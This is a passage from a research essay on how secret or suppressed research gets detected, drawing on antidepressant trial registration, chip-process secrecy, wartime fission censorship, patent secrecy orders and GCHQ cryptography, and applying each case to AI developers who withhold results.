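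The method can also miss real suppression. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew a funnel plot of the published trials for each of Turner's 12 drugs and saw no asymmetry in any of them, even though two-thirds of the bupropion trials were missing. With 51 published trials spread over 12 drugs, each plot had about four points on average. They then corrected the published results with a method like Egger's, assuming a similar bias across all the drugs. This cut the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) from 0.27 to 0.004, although the FDA's data gave 0.26 and every fluoxetine trial had been published. A different correction, which estimated how likely trials of each size were to be published, came closer, at 0.22.

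Neither version can detect a switched outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, ten of which failed but were published as successes, and concludes that nobody could have known this without the FDA's reviews.

### What compulsory registration changed

To make the list of trials public, the US government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law required sponsors (the companies, universities or others responsible for trials) to register many trials of drugs and devices and to post a summary of the results, normally within a year of finishing.

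*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials that supported FDA approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs, 101 from before the law applied and 41 from after. Registration rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results on the register rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law applied, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials were unpublished or had misleading articles, compared with one of six afterwards. Six is a small sample, and the FDA was already paying attention to companies seeking approval.

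Elsewhere compliance has been much worse. A group at Oxford led by the doctor Ben Goldacre built software that checks the registers automatically. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found results for half of the 7,274 European trials whose results were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11%. In the United States, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials, and on time or late for 64%.

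The newest figures are only a little better. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results and told them to publish regardless of the effect on their share price. In Europe, where a new law took effect in 2022, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report, of which 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 published nothing of substance. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that some sponsors uploaded documents with the data redacted or the main results missing.

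Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. Columbia Gorge News reported that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, but had fined nobody. The agency had also refused a petition to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It sent further letters to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

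Even so, the register has made missing trials easier for outsiders to find. In 2008 Turner and colleagues needed freedom-of-information files and certified letters to find 23 of them. Now *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by Oxford's Bennett Institute, lists overdue trials by name, with the sponsor and the number of days overdue. Outsiders can also compare published results with the register to find ones that were altered. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in prominent journals with their register entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them, though a discrepancy can be accidental.

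### What carries over to AI

A register of large training runs or internal evaluations could fill the FDA's role for AI. A developer would enter each one before it began, with the date, the approximate compute and what it planned to measure. Outsiders could later count the entries with no published result. This would remove much of the uncertainty Dye described about what a company's silence means.

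Registration would work better for training runs than for evaluations. The largest runs are few and expensive, and they occupy many chips for weeks, so omitting one would be risky. An evaluation may take an engineer an afternoon, so a developer could run it privately, see the result and register it only if it was good.

The FDA also had leverage, since a company that hid a trial from it risked losing permission to sell the drug. AI developers generally need no such permission, least of all for internal deployment, and current AI laws mostly require safety frameworks and incident reports, not an advance list of experiments. AI developers would also lose more than drug companies by disclosing their research, because a patent protects a drug even when its trial results are public, whereas a training method is often valuable only while it is secret.

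The largest difference from AI is that the missing antidepressant results were nearly all unfavorable. Of the 23 trials without an article, 22 had failed to show a clear benefit, so anyone who learned of a missing trial could safely lower their opinion of the drug. Hidden AI results may be successes, such as Claude Mythos in the weeks before it leaked, or embarrassments, such as the unflattering Gemini comparisons that DeepMind reportedly blocked. An unreported entry in an AI register would show that a result existed but not whether it was good or bad, and nobody knows how common each kind is.

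This also makes the funnel plot a poor tool for AI. If developers hold back both their best and worst results, the funnel can lose studies from both sides and stay symmetrical, so Egger's test would detect no asymmetry. The plot also needs many studies of the same quantity, which AI papers seldom provide.

The FDA's files suggest a way to handle results that are too valuable to publish. Most of the reviews Turner used were years old, and outsiders had needed a legal request to see many of them, but they were complete because the companies had handed over everything at the time. An AI regulator could likewise hold developers' results in confidence and release them after a few years. Training methods go out of date quickly, so the delay could probably be much shorter than the two decades between the first of those antidepressant approvals and Turner's paper.

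## How do chip makers keep processes secret, and how do rivals find out?

Chip makers hold thousands of patents but, unlike drug companies, get little protection from them and have relied more on secrecy and speed. A chip factory puts each disc of silicon, called a wafer, through hundreds of steps. A company that improves one of these steps can use the improvement for years without telling anyone, though rivals usually find out eventually.

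### What companies say protects them

The standard evidence on how companies protect inventions comes from surveys of research managers. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, received answers from 650 managers in 130 American lines of business. The managers rated each method of protecting an invention from one (not at all effective) to seven (very effective), for new products and for new processes, meaning new ways of making things. The average scores were:

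| Method | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Getting cheaper with experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Secrecy protects processes better than patents do, but patents protect products better. Levin and colleagues thought this was because a company can keep a new process inside its factory but wants customers to see and handle a new product. Patents scored poorly in most industries because competitors could legally "invent around" them. They worked best for drugs and other chemicals, where it is easy to tell whether two molecules are the same.

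Semiconductor managers rated patents 3.2 for protecting processes and 4.5 for protecting products, both close to the average for all industries. The scores are opinions on a scale with no fixed meaning, and the survey excluded companies that weren't publicly traded, so it provides little evidence about startups.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh ran a similar survey of 1,478 research laboratories in 1994 and published the results in 2000. They asked each laboratory what share of its inventions each method had worked for. For processes, secrecy came first at 51%, ahead of lead time at 38% and patents at 23%. For products, lead time (53%) and secrecy (51%) were almost level, with patents at 35%. Secrecy had come last for products in the earlier survey. The two questionnaires differed, so the size of the change is uncertain, but managers had clearly not moved towards patents. Semiconductor managers rated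 patents among the least effective methods in both surveys.

### Why chip makers patented anyway

Chip makers nevertheless patented more and more. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) covers 95 American semiconductor firms between 1979 and 1995. The industry obtained about 0.3 patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in 1982 and 0.6 in 1992, while the rate for manufacturing as a whole hardly changed.

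Interviews at seven firms suggested that chip makers built up patents to bargain with other patent holders. In 1982 the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases, which made patents easier to enforce. In 1986 Polaroid won a case against Kodak that ended with Kodak paying nearly $1 billion in damages and leaving the instant camera business. Chip makers noticed, because a single chip may use hundreds of inventions, some of which probably belong to somebody else, and a court order could now shut a factory that had cost $1 billion and would be obsolete in about five years. A firm with many patents of its own could threaten to sue back or trade licences.

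One manufacturer filed around 100 patent applications in 1993 and more than 650 in 1996. A manager said the firm already had "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" that it had not bothered to file. Hall and Ziedonis also considered whether research had become more productive, but they found that the firms with the most expensive factories accounted for most of the rise, which fits the bargaining explanation better. Their sample omits IBM, AT&T and Motorola, whose research budgets covered too many other products.

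Chip patents doubled in a decade, but much of the increase came from companies patenting inventions they previously would not have patented. An outsider who used patent counts to measure invention would therefore have overestimated the growth in research output.

### IBM's copper wiring

For about thirty years, chip makers used aluminium for the wires that connect a chip's transistors. Copper has 40% less resistance, so it allows faster chips, but it contaminates silicon and is very hard to etch into shape. IBM began working on the problem in the 1960s. In *The many faces of absorptive capacity*, Lim (2009) traced how IBM solved it and how other companies acquired the solution. Lim drew on patents, papers and interviews with about two dozen people, most of whom had worked on copper.

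IBM responded by reversing the usual order of work. It cut grooves in an insulating layer, filled them with copper and polished off the excess, instead of laying down metal and etching most of it away. The hardest step was filling deep, narrow grooves without leaving air bubbles. Around 1989 IBM's researchers found that electroplating did this very well. Electroplating means dipping the wafer in a metal solution and running a current through it, and most engineers thought it absurd to put an ultra-clean wafer into a dirty bath.

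IBM guarded this discovery for years. It rewarded the researchers with money and promotion instead of letting them publish their most sensitive work. In 1995 it hired a small equipment maker, Novellus, to build the plating machine, and forbade Novellus to reveal that they were working together. It placed the joint project in Portland, Oregon, near Intel's development site, to mislead competitors.

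Yet IBM published 40 papers on copper wiring between 1985 and 1997, five times as many as any other company. The papers covered general ideas but left out the details of the process, and some reported old results. By about 1983, IBM had results for a method that deposited copper from a chemical vapour, but it did not publish them until 1990, after it had switched to electroplating. Whether or not IBM intended it, the 1990 paper pointed outsiders towards the abandoned vapour method, and university researchers then spent years on it.

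Chip History's *IBM's development of copper interconnect for ICs* dates IBM's announcement of its first copper chips to 22 September 1997. IBM's share price rose 5% that day, and the company shipped the chips a year later. Experts had known that IBM was making progress with copper but not that it was so close to production, and a spokesman for Intel admitted that IBM had moved faster than Intel expected.

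IBM kept its choice of electroplating from most of the industry for about seven years, until it told a research consortium around 1996, but its lead in the market was much shorter. Motorola and Texas Instruments announced copper processes within weeks of IBM, and Motorola was shipping copper chips by mid-1999, about nine months after IBM. Two Taiwanese manufacturers, TSMC and UMC, started copper research in mid-1998 and were shipping by the end of 1999, without having published any papers on the subject.

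### Who carried the knowledge

Some knowledge from copper research spread through hiring. In the early 1990s IBM was in financial trouble and nearly closed its copper project, and several important researchers left for competitors and equipment suppliers. They had signed agreements not to disclose IBM's secrets, but a researcher who knows which approaches failed can save a new employer a lot of time without disclosing anything specific. Companies also hired graduate students from universities where Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers, was paying for copper research.

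Sematech paid IBM $1 million in about 1994 or 1995 for sample data on the electrical performance of its copper. IBM did not say how it had deposited the metal, but some researchers guessed the method from the data, which also helped Sematech choose electroplating. Motorola was designing a microprocessor jointly with IBM. The partnership did not cover manufacturing methods, but Motorola's engineers could infer from IBM's design rules for the chip that IBM was moving to copper.

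Suppliers mattered most at the end, when Novellus and its competitors could sell copper machines to anyone and a latecomer could buy much of the process. Earlier, according to one person in the industry, someone at IBM had let slip enough for an equipment company to work out that plating would succeed with the right bath.

Publications conveyed little beyond the broad idea. Lim found that the firms that published many papers on copper were not the quickest to adopt the technology. Motorola, with three papers, adopted it before Japan's NTT, with eight. Motorola had better contacts, including its partnership with IBM and its staff at Sematech, which did not admit foreign companies until 1999.

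Every company that brought chips with copper wiring to market in those years cut grooves first and filled them by electroplating. Several other methods were available, so the companies are unlikely to have all invented the process independently. The similarity is weaker evidence that they borrowed directly from IBM, because companies that buy machines from the same few suppliers will end up with similar processes. The interviews are better evidence that knowledge could leave IBM than of how much did, because people who had left the company had good reason to say they took nothing with them.

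### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

IBM chose when to announce its copper process, but SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, announced nothing, and outsiders discovered its progress by taking a product apart.

Chip makers label their processes in nanometres. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In 2021 the most advanced process the Chinese company SMIC openly offered was 14 nanometres, while TSMC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since 2018. The United States had restricted exports to SMIC in December 2020 to keep it from going below 10 nanometres. The Dutch government had also not allowed ASML to ship China its extreme ultraviolet machines, the best tools for printing very small features. Many outsiders therefore assumed that SMIC was stuck several years behind.

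In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyse them, reported that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip. The chip came from a Bitcoin-mining machine. Its designer, MinerVa, had been shipping the product since July 2021, so the process had been in commercial use for about a year before anyone outside noticed.

In such a teardown, engineers open the package, strip or slice the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. They measure the distances between neighbouring transistor gates, between the silicon fins that carry the current, and between the narrowest wires, then compare them with those of known processes. TechInsights concluded that SMIC's chip closely resembled TSMC's 7-nanometre design.

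The measurements are hard to dispute, but they do not show what share of SMIC's chips worked, what each one cost or how many SMIC could make. A Bitcoin chip is also a simple, repetitive design with little need for dense memory, so it was a poor guide to whether SMIC could make a phone processor. The resemblance to TSMC's design could not establish whether SMIC had copied it, hired people who knew it or reached similar dimensions because it used similar machines.

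The assumption that SMIC was stuck was weak from the start. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, by printing each layer several times with older ones. In December 2020 Liang Mong-song, SMIC's co-chief executive, wrote in a resignation letter that the company had finished developing its 7-nanometre process and could begin trial production the following April. The letter soon reached the press, and 19 months after he wrote it the teardown confirmed that SMIC had the process.

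On 29 August 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights bought one and within a week found that SMIC had made the chip on an improved 7-nanometre process. This showed that SMIC could make phone processors with that process. In September Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers. One phone could not show whether China could, and the number of phones Huawei went on to sell was better evidence.

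A third teardown disproved a supposed advance. In late 2023 Huawei started selling a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, which some commentators took as another advance by SMIC. TechInsights opened the laptop and found a chip that TSMC had made in 2020, before American rules cut Huawei off. Huawei had been using up its stock, but outsiders couldn't tell that from a breakthrough until someone opened the laptop.

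### Do process secrets last longer?

These cases suggest that a product secret generally ends when the product goes on sale, because anyone can buy one and examine it, while a process secret lasts longer because the process stays in the factory. The managers' answers partly support this. They rated taking a product apart at 4.83 for learning about a rival's products and 4.07 for learning about its processes.

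But Levin and colleagues also asked how long rivals would need to duplicate an innovation, and the answers for processes and products were similar. For a major, unpatented innovation, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries for processes and 89 for products. It was more than three years, or never, in 23 industries for processes and 15 for products. TSMC took about 18 months to go from starting research on copper chips to shipping them, which is within the usual range.

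The two results are compatible because a rival must learn that there is something to copy before duplicating it, and the survey did not measure how long that first step takes. IBM's process stayed hidden for years and then spread in months. So the rule applies better to noticing a secret than to copying it.

The rule also needs two corrections. First, selling a product exposes it only if someone with the right equipment takes an interest. Examiners took a year to get to the Bitcoin chip but less than a week to get to Huawei's phone, which the whole industry was watching. Second, some process secrets leave marks on the product. Anyone with a good microscope could see that IBM's wires were copper, and a firm was selling detailed reports on the chip almost as soon as it shipped. The plating bath recipe left no such mark, and IBM still had not published it several years after the announcement.

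### Which kind of secret is a training method?

A training method is a process, and its product is the model. Most customers never get the model itself, only its answers to questions they send to the developer's computers. A buyer of SMIC's chip could put it under a microscope, whereas a customer of Claude or Gemini can only make some guesses about the model from the service's behaviour, price and speed. Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then read off its size and architecture, much as TechInsights could measure the gaps between transistors, but the weights do not list the training data or the order of the training steps. If a developer keeps the model for internal use, outsiders do not even have its answers.

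So a training method should be harder to detect than a chip process, but it is probably easier to copy. TSMC needed new machines and a year and a half of work to use copper, even though the main idea was already public. A researcher who changes jobs can explain many training methods in an afternoon, and the new employer can often test them on chips it already has. In the withhold-or-publish rule, *Tp* is therefore short, and nearly all of the method's protection comes from rivals not knowing it. A developer thus has a stronger reason for secrecy than most chip makers have, but its secret is also more fragile, because one well-informed employee could end it by leaving.

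## How did outsiders notice, or miss, secret wartime science?

In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Two years later a Soviet physicist noticed the gap in the journals and concluded that the West was working on an atomic bomb. German physicists faced the same gap, but the bomb still surprised them. In the 1970s British and American cryptographers hid discoveries in a field where hardly anyone published, so outsiders had no gap to notice.

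### Szilard's campaign for silence

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split releases more neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, whose energy could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared such a bomb for about five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

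News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet, and that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot's group heard nothing more, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into Prague. Szilard then persuaded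 them to have the journal hold the papers back.

On 31 March Szilard and his friends proposed a plan to the French. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them, and the authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The submission date would prove who had been first. The plan would have preserved much of the benefit of publishing, because credit is a large part of what a scientist gains from a paper.

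Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the proposed secrecy pact. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along. Joliot refused. His group thought a bomb was many years away and could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. They also feared that rivals who published would win the credit, and with it the money for nuclear power. A news service had also wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the French result, so there seemed to be no secret left. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, which was probably the Washington laboratory's own report.

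Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, so one refusal was enough to end the plan. Columbia published too. On 22 April Joliot's group estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

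### How the American journals fell silent

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their fission research, but physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and persuaded others to do the same. One was Louis Turner of Princeton, who had worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

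On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not connected their work with fission, published the first step of the same process. Protests came from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a censorship system through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Smyth dates his proposal to April, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee sent the papers to other physicists for comment, released the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates.

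Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part. In April an admiral had told Szilard that the physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary. The dated submissions worked much as Szilard had planned in 1939. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California submitted two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy.

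Withholding one measurement may have hindered Germany. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and Columbia asked Fermi to keep the figure private. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart's suggestion that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war is probably too strong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad result, and the German army seems to have stayed with heavy water because pure carbon looked too expensive.

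### What Georgy Flerov noticed

By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was a lieutenant in the armed forces. When he got hold of recent foreign journals, he found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* relates. The *Physical Review* had printed the discovery he had helped make in 1940, that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, but American physicists had not responded to it. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

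Popular accounts give Flerov's letter a large role in what followed. In Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, Stalin reacts to it by summoning leading academicians and accusing them of negligence. Historians give more weight to espionage. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that arrived shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, months before Flerov wrote. The spies also had much better evidence than Flerov did, including the British government's conclusion that a uranium bomb was feasible.

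Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The Wilson Center attributes this to both pressure from scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov came back from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work. His letter probably strengthened a case that the spies had already made. But some of the evidence for the spies' importance comes from interested parties. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project (1992)*, for example, relies on the archives of the Russian foreign intelligence service, which has a reason to want the credit.

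Soviet scientists had also warned their government based on published papers. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* argued from recent research, most of it published abroad, that a chain reaction in uranium was possible (Maslov, 1941). The Soviet government started a bomb programme only after its spies reported.

Flerov correctly inferred from the silence about fission that the Americans were working on a bomb, but his evidence was weaker than his success suggests. The strength of a signal can be measured by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is if someone is hiding progress than if nobody is. Silence about fission was almost certain if the Americans were building a bomb, but it was also quite likely if they were not, because censorship soon covered every field of military interest and many nuclear physicists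 had moved to radar. TIME reported that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

The silence began before there was much of a bomb project to hide. In mid-1940 the government's uranium committee was almost inactive, and the physicists were withholding papers because they feared Germany. A reader who inferred an American bomb project from the silence that summer would have been wrong. Suppose the chance of silence was 95% with a bomb project and 60% without one. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, enough to raise a reader's estimate that a project existed from 50% to just over 60%.

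Flerov drew on what he already knew as well as on the missing papers. He knew that fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with nearly a hundred papers in 1939 alone, so a complete stop stood out. He also understood the physics well enough to think, before he checked the journals, that a bomb was feasible and a project probable. Even so, he could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got, and their first chain reaction was still some eight months away.

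### What Germany and the Allies got wrong

German physicists could suspect American interest in uranium without reading about it in journals. According to Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, later attributed his government's new interest in nuclear physics to worry about an American bomb. But the Germans missed the scale of the American effort and how close it was to success. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

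By 1942 the German project's leaders had decided that Germany could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and they seem to have assumed that nobody else could either. They were also used to wartime secrecy, so the missing American papers may not have seemed unusual.

The Allies made the opposite mistake and overestimated German progress. In 1942 James Conant, one of the heads of American war research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. Germany had good physicists, uranium mines and control of a Norwegian plant that made heavy water. These resources showed that Germany could have a serious project, but neither they nor German secrecy could establish how far it had got. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not yet achieved a chain reaction.

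Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, had come closer to the truth early in the war. He read the lists of university lectures that a German physics journal printed each term and saw that most physicists were teaching their usual courses in their usual places. A very large secret project would have taken many of them away. The lists were better evidence than a shortage of papers, because inventing a whole timetable of lectures would have been much harder for censors than stopping a paper.

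### The magazine editor and Los Alamos

According to an often-told story, an outsider named John W. Campbell located the American project from a magazine's mailing list. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, which was popular with scientists and engineers. He supposedly noticed many subscribers changing their addresses to the Santa Fe area of New Mexico, near the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, and guessed why.

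In March 1944 the magazine printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill that described a uranium bomb in some detail. Army counter-intelligence agents questioned Campbell, who explained that the science came from published work. These events are well documented, but the subscription story is much less certain. It seems to come from what Campbell and his circle said after the war, and is best treated as an anecdote.

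The story is plausible, since everyone at Los Alamos shared one Santa Fe post office box and a cluster of subscribers there would have been easy to see. But an aircraft factory, a weapons range or a radar school could have produced the same cluster, since all of them employed likely readers of the magazine. Campbell could have learned from his subscriber list that technical people were moving to Santa Fe, but he would have needed to know about fission already to guess that they were building an atomic bomb.

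### What secrecy orders cost

In July 1940 the US Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might endanger public safety or defence. An inventor under such an order could not get a patent while it lasted, and from 1941 could go to prison for disclosing the invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one patent application in 25. In fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, more than half of applications were placed under secrecy orders at the wartime peak.

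Gross first compared companies by the share of their wartime applications that became secret. Companies with a higher share in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Patent records cannot show whether a company stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross suspects that companies stopped inventing, because if they had only stopped applying, the effect should have been strongest among large companies, which find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

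Gross used the end of the programme to study how secrecy affected other inventors. The government lifted nearly all remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually been secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original, then faded. So inventors eventually took up the ideas again, but the inventions that would have come in between were probably delayed or never made.

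The orders did keep information out of print. Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than the rest until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but it does not show what foreign governments knew. The Manhattan Project also kept its work out of print, but Soviet spies reported on it from inside.

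Peacetime secrecy orders continue under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, on a much smaller scale. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had spent time under such an order. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the researchers went back a step:

1. They listed the older, public patents that each secret patent had built on.
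2. They matched these with similar older patents that had led to ordinary, public inventions. The two groups had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order.
3. They counted the citations each group received while the order was in force.

The main sample included only secrecy orders lasting more than three years. It had 505 older patents that led to secret inventions and 1,244 that led to public ones. The patents that led to secret inventions received about 40% fewer citations during the secret period, or 29% fewer when estimated with a statistical model designed for counts. The loss did not reverse in the five years after the secret patents came out.

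The researchers checked their method on orders lasting less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the patent office did not publish applications before granting them anyway, and the researchers found none. They also considered whether rival inventors had carried on but hidden their work. The drop was larger among companies without defence contracts, which had less reason to hide their work, so at least some inventions probably never happened. Officials chose which inventions to make secret, so this was not an experiment. A subject sensitive enough to attract an order may differ from its matched pair in ways that patent records do not capture.

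Other inventors bear this loss, much as outside researchers do when an AI developer withholds a safety method. The 29–40% figure does not apply directly to AI, because someone can often rediscover a training method in months, while most secret inventions in the study stayed hidden for years.

### How long cryptographers kept their lead

Encryption used to require the sender and the recipient to share a secret key before they could communicate. In public-key encryption, the recipient instead publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. Much of internet security now depends on this method.

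James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in January 1970 that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of their internal reports and of the first public papers on the same ideas.

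The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s kept secret a powerful way to break codes, called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and studies how the differences change. DES mixes the key into each message with an operation that cancels out when the attacker compares the two, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key, and eventually work out the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, says that the team knew of the method by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. The US government adopted DES in 1977. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, the team published nothing on the method for fear of helping other countries.

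| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Lead | Official or insider disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| Encryption using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Written up August 1976, thought of earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months | December 1997 |
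| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990, with parts in 1988 | About 16 years | May 1994 |

These leads lasted from a few months to about 16 years, and who had been first stayed secret for even longer. *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, by the journalist Duncan Campbell, dates GCHQ's disclosure to 16 December 1997. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) gives 1 December, but an email from the cryptographer Matt Blaze, *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), drew attention to the paper on the 16th. GCHQ said that it had changed only the format of the reports it put on the web. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ would not provide copies of the originals, so nobody could check that the text was unaltered. Whitfield Diffie, who had publicly discovered public-key cryptography with Martin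 Hellman, accepted GCHQ's claim to have been first.

Outsiders had some hints. In the early 1980s Diffie heard about a speech in which the NSA's director said that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. In 1982 Diffie met Ellis, who told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. GCHQ did not confirm anything for another fifteen years.

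Ellis's remark was fair, because GCHQ made little use of its lead. It had concluded that Cocks's method was too expensive to use, Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Williamson wrote in a 1970s report that he had come to doubt the whole theory and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. He could ask only colleagues with clearance, whereas an academic could have asked experts anywhere. Duncan Campbell reports that American engineers who built devices to monitor nuclear tests first learned of public-key methods from *Scientific American*, and that by 1986 the devices were in use around a Soviet test site.

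No outsider seems to have inferred the GCHQ work from missing papers. Fission had been a busy public research subject before papers on it stopped appearing, but the public-key idea had never appeared in public, so nobody expected papers on it. Research withheld by AI developers may be harder to detect than either. They still publish a great deal, so a missing method may leave no visible gap, and a method that nobody outside has thought of certainly leaves none.

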